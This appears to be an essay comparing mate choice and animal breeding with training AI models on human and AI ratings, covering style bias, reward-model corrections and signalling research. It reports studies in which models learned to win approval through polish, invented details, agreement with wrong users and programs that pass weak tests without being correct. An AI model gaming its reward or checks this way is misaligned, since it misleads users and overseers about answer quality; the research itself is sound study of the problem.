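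Some developers and researchers train models on the models' own judgements, and the outputs can go badly wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems with its own verdicts as the reward, under conditions that kept it from reasoning at length. It ended up approving nearly all of its answers, though only about a fifth were correct, as before. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted far more of the wrong answers than before, so the answers had become more persuasive even to a judge whose standards hadn't changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar collapse, in which accuracy first improved and later fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Both results can be explained without a change in taste.

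Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experimental analogue to an inherited link in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models a trait, such as flattery, misanthropy or a superstitious optimism they called "lucky", and then trained each generation on text from the one before. When the models only imitated their predecessors, the traits usually persisted or faded. In one series, the lucky trait grew stronger when the first model had learned from 24 examples but died out when it had learned from 26. When the models learned from free-form documents instead of conversations, only 12 of 270 runs counted as amplification.

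In preference training, by contrast, each round trained the model to prefer the latest generation's responses to the original model's. When every round continued from the previous model, the lucky trait and a mystical, effusive one called "bliss" grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, and the sentences became very short. This growth mostly disappeared when every round restarted from the original model.

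This is good evidence of what a link between taste and output would do, but not that one exists, because Roe and colleagues built the changing preference into the experiment as a stand-in for users who always like the newest model best. The restarted runs are perhaps more useful, because the trait didn't escalate even though the favoured responses still came from the latest model. A preference that follows the output therefore doesn't produce escalation if each generation loses what the last one gained.

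### AI words in human speech and writing

People could also link taste to output. If they read a lot of AI text, come to like its style and then rate AI answers, their ratings would pass that preference on to the next model.

People's language has changed since ChatGPT appeared. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises research on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) describes a similar rise in news writing, with no such rise in comparable words that AI doesn't overuse. Punctuation has changed too. According to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), the share of medical preprints with at least one em dash in the discussion section was roughly flat before 2022 and reached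 20.3% in 2025. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that the rise in em dashes had sped up in all four collections of scientific abstracts it examined.

Written text is weak evidence that people have changed how they write, because an AI system may have written it. Speech is better evidence, although speakers sometimes read from a script. At least one change in writing also began before ChatGPT could have caused it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, dates the start of a rise in word length to 2021 or 2022. The conference's first papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT appeared in 2024.

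More basically, people can use a word without preferring it. Someone may say "delve" because they heard it recently, and still choose the plainer of two answers. Some evidence suggests that models' overuse of these words began with human feedback, which would mean that raters' choices have reached other people's speech. A loop would also require those speakers to reward the words more when they rate the next model, which word counts can't show.

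### Has exposure changed what people like?

Many people like AI writing. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people who wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI version of it preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), general readers also favoured AI prose for its quality, even when the model had only received instructions and examples. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that expert readers strongly preferred human writing in that condition, and favoured AI writing only after developers had fine-tuned the models on good books. The difference between the groups suggests that experience shapes taste. But these studies all recorded preferences at one time, so they don't measure m, which concerns change.

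The best data on change come from votes in Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used 1.26 million blind votes between models whose versions never changed. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or declare both answers bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in each of fourteen pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder questions and changes to the website didn't explain the rise.

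Yet the ranking held steady. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. A relative preference behaves this way in Lande's model, where the standard rises with the average tail length but y, the strength of the preference for extra length, stays the same. The voters raised their standard but showed no sign of a larger y.

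That conclusion is only tentative for style. Chen and colleagues used the votes to define which model was stronger and had no text to examine, so they could have missed a growing preference for bold text or long answers. To detect it, researchers would need to have new voters judge old answers again and estimate the weights on style separately for each month.

Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested exposure more directly, using faces, in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*. They asked 570 Americans to assess job applicants. Some participants saw eight profiles with attractive AI faces among the real candidates, while others saw ordinary photographs in their place. Participants who saw the AI faces advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, while the other group advanced 77.4% of the same candidates. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

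This too looks like a higher standard rather than a stronger appetite, and it lasted for at least part of one session. The researchers deliberately picked very attractive AI faces, which averaged 5.75 out of 7 against 2.99 for the real ones, and the faces differed in more than beauty. Image generators also don't seem to be making faces steadily more attractive. Human raters scored Midjourney's faces above photographs by 0.97 points, then 1.57, then 1.62 over three versions, while OpenAI's lead fell from 2.06 to 1.81 between two.

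People report little change in their preferences. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 returning participants agreed that their instructions for an ideal AI, written about 22 months earlier, still represented their preferences. But they could see their old instructions when they answered, and people readily defend choices they never made, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers found.

### Learning to spot and avoid AI mannerisms

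If people tire of a mannerism once they associate it with AI, m is negative and the mannerism should stop spreading sooner. The word "delve" fits this pattern. In the conference papers, it rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. But "underscore", which is on the same published list of AI words, kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. If authors were avoiding words they knew to be suspicious, they would probably have avoided "underscore" too. Newer models may just use "delve" less often.

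Readers also disagree about what to avoid. In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), students most consistently described AI writing as neutral and lacking in emotion or opinion, while Wikipedia editors complained that it was too enthusiastic and not neutral enough. Each group probably notices what is out of place in its own kind of text. Such aversions would push models in different directions instead of limiting a single style.

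Suppressing one mannerism can bring out another. AI stories name characters Elara and Elias far more often than human stories do. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) gave 20 models a list of banned names, and the models began to overuse other names, many of which no real person seems to have. A reader who had learned to treat Elara as a sign of AI writing would have to learn new signs. This resembles McCoy and Haig's proxy treadmill, except that the models in this experiment weren't under selection to fool anyone.

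### Can a lab afford a plain style?

Taste can also keep a style in place without growing stronger. In McCoy and Haig's argument, a female risks having unattractive sons. A lab that decides what to reward in training faces a similar risk, because voters and users whose tastes the lab doesn't control will judge its model.

Chatbot Arena's staff noticed in 2024 that plainer models might be ranked too low. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why Anthropic's Claude ranked so low when its users thought better of it. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the arena, announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts after an adjustment for length, headers, bold text and lists. LMArena, as the arena was later renamed, said it developed an adjustment for emotional tone as well because recent models seemed more expressive than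 their predecessors. McCoy and Haig expect a chooser to add a new test in this way when the old ones no longer suffice.

The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 is the clearest case of a lab catering to voters. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests and changed its rules. With the adjustment for style, Meta's experimental version fell only from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. But the version the public could download ranked about 32nd, below several older rivals, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. So length and formatting can't account for most of the gap. Warmth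 and enthusiasm may account for more of it, or the two versions may have differed in substance.

Labs could also test many versions privately and publish only the best score. A paper that Willison discussed the same month criticised this practice, though some of its authors had themselves submitted models to the arena for Cohere, a competitor. If ten versions were equally capable, picking the best would raise the published score by about 1.54 standard deviations of their scores, whether the scores differed through luck or because some layouts were more popular. Surge AI accuses LMArena's voters of rewarding confidence over truth, citing a winning answer that equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9-by-13-inch one. Surge has an interest in the dispute because it sells data to AI developers, and one bad vote is weak evidence about millions of others.

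This evidence shows that style can lower a model's place on a leaderboard, but it is much less clear whether style also drives users away. In spring 2025 OpenAI listed "fewer emojis" among the improvements in a GPT-4o update, as Willison noted, so it evidently didn't expect people to leave over the change. It also released the concise GPT-5.3, which ranked 47th on the French arena's leaderboard before any adjustment for style. A male bird that no female chooses has no offspring, but a model that ranks 47th can still have millions of users, who may want it for programming or may already pay for it. A lab could measure the effect on users by giving a random group of them a plainer version of the same model and counting how many still used it some months later.

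## What keeps appearances informative?

Appearance remains a useful guide to quality when low-quality animals can't copy the look of better ones, or must give up more to do so, and when choosers who fall for a fake leave fewer descendants. These conditions keep some animal signals reliable, but they give human raters almost no protection against a polished wrong answer. Developers therefore have to add their own safeguards, some of which look more effective in testing than they are in use.

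### Signals that are hard to copy

Some signals are reliable because they are physically linked to the quality they indicate. Biologists call such a signal an index. One example is the roar of a red deer stag. Its resonant frequencies depend on the length of the vocal tract, which is longer in bigger stags, and hinds prefer the roars of larger males. Stags exaggerate their size by pulling the larynx down the neck as they roar, but it can go no further than the breastbone. Because rival stags all do the same, hinds can still tell a large one from a small one.

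Length, bold text and a confident tone don't depend on whether an answer is correct, but a few kinds of AI output do. If a developer asks for the leap-year rule as a short program and runs it on the years 1900 and 2000, a program that counts every fourth year as a leap year will get 1900 wrong, however neat the code looks. A mathematical proof accepted by a proof-checking program is even closer to an index, a signal that can't be faked, because a false statement should have no such proof. A list of references is weaker evidence, because an invented reference looks real until somebody looks it up.

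### The handicap argument

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of good condition because it is a burden that only a male in good condition can survive. Many biologists doubted that this could work until Alan Grafen published a mathematical version in 1990. In Grafen's model, a signal is reliable if making it slightly bigger harms a low-quality male more, relative to what he gains, than it harms a high-quality one.

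Tail length can reveal a male's quality if extra length harms weaker males more, whatever the total harm. Suppose that each unit of tail length brings a male one extra offspring through mating, and that a tail of length a reduces his offspring by a²/(2q) through lower survival, where q is his quality. He then has the most offspring when a = q. A male of quality 2 grows a tail of length 2 and a male of quality 1 grows a tail of length 1, so females can infer quality from the tail. If the weaker male also grew a tail of length 2, he would gain one offspring through mating and lose 1.5 through lower survival. Now suppose that the reduction is a²/2 for every male. They all grow a tail of length 1 and lose half an offspring each, but females can't infer quality from the tail.

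Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued in 2020 that Grafen's model doesn't support Zahavi's idea, because nothing in it requires honest males to waste anything. On their view, reliability depends on how much cheating would harm the sender, and an honest sender may never suffer that harm. Paper wasps fit this description, though their signal is for rivals and not mates. The black patches on their faces probably take few resources to grow, but when researchers painted wasps to look stronger than they were, rivals treated them more aggressively. The criticism also means that biologists testing the argument need to show more than that an ornament harms its bearer, since it did so in both halves of the example. They need to show that the same increase in the ornament harms poor males more.

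Polish on an AI answer fails this test. A bold heading takes a few extra words to generate whether the leap-year rule below it is right or wrong. The KL penalty is the closest thing in training to a burden on producing polish. The penalty itself doesn't depend on correctness, so it would fall more heavily on polished wrong answers only if the starting model rarely produced them.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

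The economist Michael Spence had described the same condition in 1973 for job applicants who use education to signal ability. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether written applications used to meet this condition and whether generative AI ended that. They used data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a short proposal and a price. Their sample covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

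A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the particular job. The researchers also measured the time between a worker's first click on the job post and their application. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more closely and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could see the tailoring but not the time spent. A one standard deviation increase in tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250.

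In April 2023 the platform added a button that writes the proposal. Proposals written with it averaged 11.88 on the scale, compared with 5.16 for those from before ChatGPT. In the last four months of the data, one standard deviation of tailoring was worth only $14.85. Tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result, though time spent still did, almost as strongly as before. Careful workers were still better, but employers could no longer recognise them by their writing.

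To estimate who gains and loses, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real employers still gave tailoring some weight in 2024. The simulation also relies on ability levels that the researchers inferred from workers' prices and effort.

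Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same button using 5.8 million applications from 2023. Workers who had tailored their letters least gained the most from it. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between a worker's reputation score and hearing back rose by 22%. Choosers on McCoy and Haig's proxy treadmill would also switch to another test, but relying on reputation makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. The researchers found no change in how many jobs employers filled or workers completed. That doesn't contradict the simulation, where the main change was in who got the work.

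When AI makes pitches easier to write, they can become either more or less informative about the sender's expertise. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models the quality of a pitch as the sum of the sender's effort, expertise, boost from AI and random noise. If expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, the pitch accounts for 50% of the variation in expertise without AI. Adding an AI boost that has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to expertise lowers the figure to 44%. If the boost instead correlates with expertise at 0.4, the figure rises to 54%, and if it correlates at −0.4, the figure falls to 35%. The effect again depends on whether good or poor senders find it easier to look better.

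Cowgill and colleagues asked job candidates and entrepreneurs to write pitches with and without ChatGPT. ChatGPT access raised the errors of employers and investors by 4–9% overall. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately. A cue can also reverse its meaning. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed data that included 2.1 million preprints and found that AI use had reversed the link between complex writing and a paper's quality. A reader who still took complex prose as a good sign would now judge papers less accurately than one who ignored it.

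For AI answers, the corresponding measurement would be whether training on ratings adds more polish to correct answers than to wrong ones.

### Choosers who pay for their mistakes

Selection on choosers can also keep a preference useful. In some Mexican splitfin fish, males have a yellow band on the tail that resembles a wriggling insect larva, and females bite at it. Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez reported in 2005 that in species with more conspicuous bands, females were less likely to treat the band as food, although it still attracted them to males. A female who keeps snapping at tails wastes effort she could spend on real prey. Selection could therefore separate the feeding response from the sexual one without any female noticing her mistake.

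The less a bad choice harms the chooser, the weaker this safeguard is. In Lande's model, a bad choice does a female no harm, so nothing corrects her preference. A paid rater is in much the same position, because they earn the same fee whether they choose the wrong leap-year answer or the right one. An ordinary user may be harmed by believing the wrong answer, but can go on rating answers afterwards.

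Employers on Freelancer.com are in between, since a bad hire costs them money but doesn't usually stop them from hiring again. Cui and colleagues found that experienced employers reduced their reliance on tailored letters more than inexperienced ones did. They may have learned from disappointing hires, or just seen enough applications to notice the change.

Paying raters for accuracy gives them a stake in the result, but it doesn't help if they can't see the difference they're asked to judge. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) asked 4,600 people to tell AI-written self-presentations from human ones, including dating profiles. In the main experiments, participants were right 50–52% of the time, about chance, and paying for correct answers about the dating profiles didn't noticeably help. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment also earned more for judging correctly,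 yet they approved many wrong answers.

A company can imitate selection more directly by including some comparisons with known answers and dropping raters who often get them wrong. It doesn't need to know why they fail. But this works only on questions the company can already answer, and a rater who carefully checks answers about leap years may still choose answers about tax for their bold headings.

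### Searching for biases

Developers, unlike animals, can change one feature of an answer, leave the rest alone and see how the chooser responds. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automated this test and used it on Skywork-V2-8B, then the top open reward model on a leading benchmark.

In their method, a language model looks at answers and their scores and suggests features that the reward model might score highly. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature with as few other changes as possible. The search is itself a form of selection, because it keeps features that raise the reward but make the answer worse according to an AI judge, produces variations on them and repeats the process. One line of candidates began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward, and ended with three spaces between words, which raised it.

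The search produced 17 candidate biases, and 10 of them held up on new prompts. For questions about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that quoted a named official. More generally, adding invented details of any kind raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, although the AI judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time. An AI judge also has biases, but it's hard to see why anyone would want triple spacing or invented facts.

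### Subtracting a bias

Once developers have measured a bias, they can try to remove it from the score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this inside five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. To find the bias against hedging, they compared each model's internal activity on answers that began "I'm not entirely sure" with its activity on the same answers stated directly. The average difference gives a direction associated with hedging, and the researchers removed the activity along that direction before the model computed its score. Before the correction, hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The correction reduced this penalty in all five models and left their average score on a general benchmark at 70.1%.

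Corrections can also go too far. Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer reward models, built to avoid favouring long answers, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

A correction may also succeed on the data that developers use to check it and fail once they use the reward model to choose answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested an existing method that fits a curve to reward against length and subtracts it. In the audit data, which pooled answers to many prompts, the method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. They then looked at best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to the same prompt (64 in this case) and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Because this selection is among answers to a single prompt, the relevant correlation is the one among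 those answers.

| Current reward model | Correlation with length, same prompt | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 |

Three of the four depended on length more after the correction than before, and all four now favoured short answers.

Suppose answers to essay questions average 400 words and a score of 3, while answers to factual questions average 100 words and a score of 0. Across all the answers, each extra 100 words goes with one more point, even if length makes no difference among answers to the same question. Subtracting that trend from the scores removes the overall correlation between length and score, but a 500-word essay now scores one point less than an equally good 400-word essay.

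This correction made the selected answers slightly worse for two of the five reward models in the full test and slightly better for two. Fein and colleagues' method did better, moving the correlation towards zero in all five and improving the selected answers for four. But the same two researchers lead both papers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small language model with a length penalty, which lowered the reward as the answer got longer. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

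The formula for correlated traits predicts side effects of this kind. Subtracting λ points per unit of length changes the average of any other feature by about

−λ × Cov(length, feature) / τ

If shorter answers tend to sound more certain because they leave out caveats, the covariance is negative and confidence rises. The researchers suggest much the same explanation but didn't test it directly. They used only one policy and one reward model, and the estimate of 41% has an uncertainty range of 29% to 52%.

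### Retraining on reweighted comparisons

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted the training data instead of correcting the finished score. They estimated how giving each comparison more weight would change a reward model's performance, chose weights that should make the model rely less on style, and retrained it.

The benchmark used to measure the result pairs right and wrong answers written in plainer or fancier styles. The correct answer is fancier in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the wrong answer is fancier in hard pairs.

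| Pairs | Original accuracy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Whole benchmark | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on the normal pairs barely changed, so the new reward model was less affected by the style of answers but no better at identifying correct ones. The researchers chose the weights using results on this benchmark, so a second benchmark is a more independent check. Accuracy there fell by 1.4 points.

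### Does removing style remove information?

The main objection to all these corrections is that if good answers usually look better, a chooser who ignores looks throws away useful evidence. The 14 points lost on easy pairs illustrate this. By these figures, retraining would make a reward model more accurate only where polished wrong answers are at least about as common as polished right ones. The French arena may not meet that condition, since adjusting its ranking for style slightly weakened the ranking's agreement with capability benchmarks.

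The model of substance and polish shows when the objection matters. With the earlier values (a = 0.3, b = 0.6, τ = 1) and a correlation of 0.3, training raises average substance by 0.48 and polish by 0.69. If the developer subtracts all the reward for polish, substance rises by only 0.30. But the developer can then train harder by lowering τ to 0.625, which brings the gain in substance back to 0.48 while polish rises by only 0.14. If the correlation is instead −0.7, with τ = 1, subtracting the reward for polish turns a 0.12 loss in substance into a gain of 0.30.

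But if the reward model can't detect substance at all (a = 0), polish is its only evidence, and subtracting it reduces the gain in substance from 0.18 to zero, no matter how hard the developer trains. Style corrections therefore make most sense where raters and reward models can already judge much of the content, because elsewhere a correction may remove the only useful evidence they have.

Rewarding a policy for polish also makes polished wrong answers more common, so a cue that was worth using on the starting model's answers may not be worth using on later ones. This is a good reason to correct a reward model before training, even if the correction slightly lowers its accuracy on the starting model's answers.

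Agreement with the user is harder to correct than length or hedging. Fein and colleagues gave reward models questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Deleting the component for agreement couldn't reduce this without making the models worse in other ways, such as rejecting correct suggestions. This is to be expected, because agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer.

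### Better judgements and checkable outcomes

Developers can also improve the judgements themselves. Changing the instructions is easy, but asking people to judge the fidelity of pictures seemed only to weaken their preference for attractive faces. More time and better tools should help more, because they let raters see substance they would otherwise have to guess at. The best evidence is Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, in which training on delayed verdicts led to far less regret.

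Careful judgements cost more, but a developer may not need as many. If the achievable gain grows with √log M, as Aouad and colleagues derived, then cutting the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 30,000 reduces that gain by only about 10%. The same budget would then pay for ten times as long on each comparison. The rater in the leap-year example would have ten minutes instead of one, which is enough time to look up whether 1900 was a leap year.

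The most thorough solution is to replace raters' taste with an outcome that a computer can check. If the developer rewards a program for passing its tests, or a solution for reaching the right number, a bold heading doesn't affect the reward. Polish can still change, but only if it happens to accompany correct answers. The check has to cover what matters, though. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but were barely more correct than before. No comparable check exists for a letter of condolence or a short story.

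Where answers can be checked, a developer can create the unequal penalty that the handicap argument requires. Suppose a model states its confidence as a probability p and loses (1 − p)² points if its answer is right and p² points if it is wrong. A model that claims 90% confidence loses an average of 0.09 points if it is right 90% of the time, and 0.33 if it is right 60% of the time. The second model would lose only 0.24 by stating 60%. This rule makes stated confidence a reliable signal because a model loses more points on average by overstating its confidence than by stating it accurately.

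Several of these safeguards have counterparts in mate choice. A checkable outcome works like an index, and an extra question for raters is like a female's second test of a male. The delayed verdict also has a parallel, since kittiwakes that fail to hatch their eggs are more likely to change partners the following year. Dropping bad raters resembles selection on choosers but is much faster, because selection can weaken a harmful preference only over generations in which the females who have it raise fewer young. Subtracting a measured bias and retraining on reweighted comparisons have no real counterpart. A female widowbird never sees the same male with and without his long tail, so she can't measure her bias, and she can't relearn her taste from better examples.

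## Is breeding for looks a closer comparison than mate choice?

Breeding for looks is the closer comparison in most respects, because breeders, like AI developers, have a purpose and can change what they select for. Someone who chooses an attractive partner may get exactly what they wanted even if the couple never has children, because reproductive fitness need not be anyone's goal. A developer, however, wants useful answers and relies on raters to get them, so a rater who prefers an answer with a bold heading to one with the correct leap-year rule works against the developer's goal.

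### Is fitness evolution's goal?

John and colleagues call fit offspring the peahen's goal, but only as shorthand. People who write about AI have argued at length over whether this shorthand is fair. A common argument is that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts a person's own offspring and the help they give to relatives who carry the same genes. Humans still use contraception, so, on this argument, an AI system trained towards one goal might also end up pursuing another.

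In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala (2023) rejects the first step. Sotala imagines owning 100 moths and preferring pale ones. One gene has a pale version and a dark version, and 60% of the copies are pale. Sotala breeds every moth with two pale copies, three-quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark copies. If every chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each pale copy leaves 45 copies on average and each dark copy leaves 32.5, so the pale share rises to 67.5%.

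Those two averages are the fitnesses of the two versions. Sotala wanted pale moths, and the fitnesses measure how strongly that preference favoured the pale version, so it would be odd to say that Sotala was breeding moths for fitness. The arithmetic would be the same if birds did the selecting by eating the moths they could see.

A commenter called leogao replies that cause and effect differ between breeding and the wild. A breeder can choose pale or dark moths at random, and that choice then determines which moths are fit. In the wild, the surroundings determine which moths survive, and the colour follows from that. Dark moths spread in England's sooty cities, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. Leogao therefore thinks survival and reproduction are closer to what evolution optimises than any particular colour is. This seems to be the right explanation of why the colour changed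 twice, but it doesn't mean that anyone wants fitness.

Another commenter points out that a man could have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, yet hardly any man tries. Sotala answers that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so evolution never selected for using them. Sotala accepts that a behaviour can outlast its original purpose when circumstances change, and leogao says this is enough for the argument about AI. They still disagree about how far human behaviour has departed from what evolution favoured. Sotala stresses that most people still want children, and gave the post the alternative title *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*.

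Biologists have a more careful version of the claim that fitness is a goal. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, argues that selection tends to produce organisms that act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. This can be true even though average fitness sometimes falls. In a textbook example that Sotala cites, some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which die. Once the trees take over, they shade one another and bear less fruit than the bushes did.

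The goal is also vague if it is meant to apply across species. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* compares species by different measures of success. The winner by number of individuals is a tiny bacterium with a population of about 10²⁸, by mass it is probably trees, and by energy flow it is algae and grasses. However, biologists normally use fitness to compare variants within a population, where this problem doesn't arise.

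The question is easier to settle for AI training. In the Price equation that Soubki and colleagues used, an output's gain in probability takes the place of relative fitness in biology. The equation doesn't include the developer's goal, so an answer that gains probability because of its bold heading is fit by definition, even if it incorrectly lists 1900 as a leap year.

Another commenter on Sotala's post makes a similar point about reward, which determines how strongly a training step changes the model. The commenter cites an experiment in which a simulated mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. The researchers could call this a failure because they had wanted the mouse to find cheese. Breeders could make the same complaint about their animals, but mate choice has no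 outside party who could make it.

### Flat-faced dogs

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) suggests that animal breeding is a better analogy for machine learning than natural selection. It replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues partly from evolution that advanced AI is likely to be disastrous. Christiano, who was also first author on the backflip experiment, called natural selection a fairly weak analogy, mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would probably have those traits, at least across the range of behaviour people show today. This was one of many disagreements he listed, mostly without argument.

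A later forum post, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, develops the idea. Breeders control how their animals live and which ones reproduce, much as developers choose the training text and the reward. The post treats dogs as a fairly reassuring case. They have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

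Dogs bred for their looks are less reassuring. The RSPCA, a British animal charity, published a report on them called *The shape of suffering* (Brown, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). It lists flattened faces, shortened limbs, missing tails, excess skin and hairlessness among the features that people deliberately breed into pets.

A flat face harms a dog by narrowing its airway. *Anatomical, functional, and blood-born predictors of severity of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome*, a study of French Bulldogs, describes tight nostrils, misplaced tissue inside the nose, an overlong soft palate and an underdeveloped windpipe. The tongue is large for the mouth. During exercise or in warm weather, the dog has to suck air in harder, which makes the soft tissue swell and narrows the airway further. A short muzzle also has less moist lining to cool the dog, so it overheats more easily. News.at's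 *Hunde mit platten Nasen schnarchen und kollabieren häufig* (2026) reports that some flat-faced dogs turn bluish purple and collapse. Surgery can relieve the symptoms, but the vets in that report say owners seldom agree to it.

None of this has stopped the breed from spreading. The French Bulldog rose from 12th place in American Kennel Club rankings in 2012 to first in 2022, and Switzerland's registered population grew from 8,429 in 2016 to 16,015 in 2023. In Britain the breed rose from 14th in 2013 to third in 2024, according to *Owner Awareness, Motivation and Ethical Considerations in the Choice of Brachycephalic Breeds*. French Bulldogs have high fitness in Sotala's sense, because people keep breeding them. The dog bears most of the harm but doesn't choose which dogs are bred, so its suffering changes breeding only if owners or breeders care enough to act on it.

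The comparison with AI is weaker in one important way, because a breeder who selects for a flat face wants the face itself and isn't using it as a proxy for something hidden. The face becomes a proxy only if the buyer mainly wants a healthy companion and assumes that an appealing puppy will be one. The breeder is therefore most like a developer who wants high ratings and doesn't much care whether the answers are right.

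Breeders can, at least in principle, change the rule they use to choose parents. Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, graded the breathing of 898 dogs from 14 breeds and measured their body shape to see which features were associated with BOAS. A breeder could use such grades to choose parents that breathe well. The British Veterinary Association has also promoted discussion of new health checks for breeding dogs, which Mullineaux introduces in *BVA Congress*. Whether breeders adopt such checks depends largely on whether buyers and kennel clubs ask for them.

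### Even-coloured tomatoes

Tomato breeding is a better match, because breeders selected for a trait that reduced a quality the people eating the fruit wanted. For about 70 years, they favoured tomatoes that were a uniform pale green before ripening, unlike older varieties, which have dark green shoulders near the stem. The uniform colour makes it easier to judge when a crop is ready and helps the fruit ripen to the even red that shoppers like, but the ripe fruit is less sweet.

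Powell and colleagues identified the gene responsible in a 2012 paper, which appears with teaching notes as Science in the Classroom's *It's not easy being green tomatoes*. The normal gene codes for a protein of 310 amino acids that switches on genes that build chloroplasts, the parts of a plant cell that make sugar from light. The pale varieties have one extra letter of DNA in this gene. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so the extra letter shifts every later group and creates an early stop signal. The resulting protein has only 80 amino acids and doesn't work.

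Leaves have a second, similar gene that does the same job, but the fruit depends almost entirely on the damaged one. A plant with pale fruit can therefore have healthy leaves while the chloroplasts in its fruit are poorly developed. Most of a tomato's sugar comes from the leaves, but the green fruit produces up to a fifth of its own. Powell and colleagues report that fruit with the working gene had 10% more soluble solids, which are largely sugars, than fruit with the damaged one.

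To test the explanation, the researchers suppressed the working gene, and the dark shoulders turned pale. They also gave a pale variety a working version from another plant, and its ripe fruit had 40% more glucose and fructose and 21% more soluble solids, with no loss of yield.

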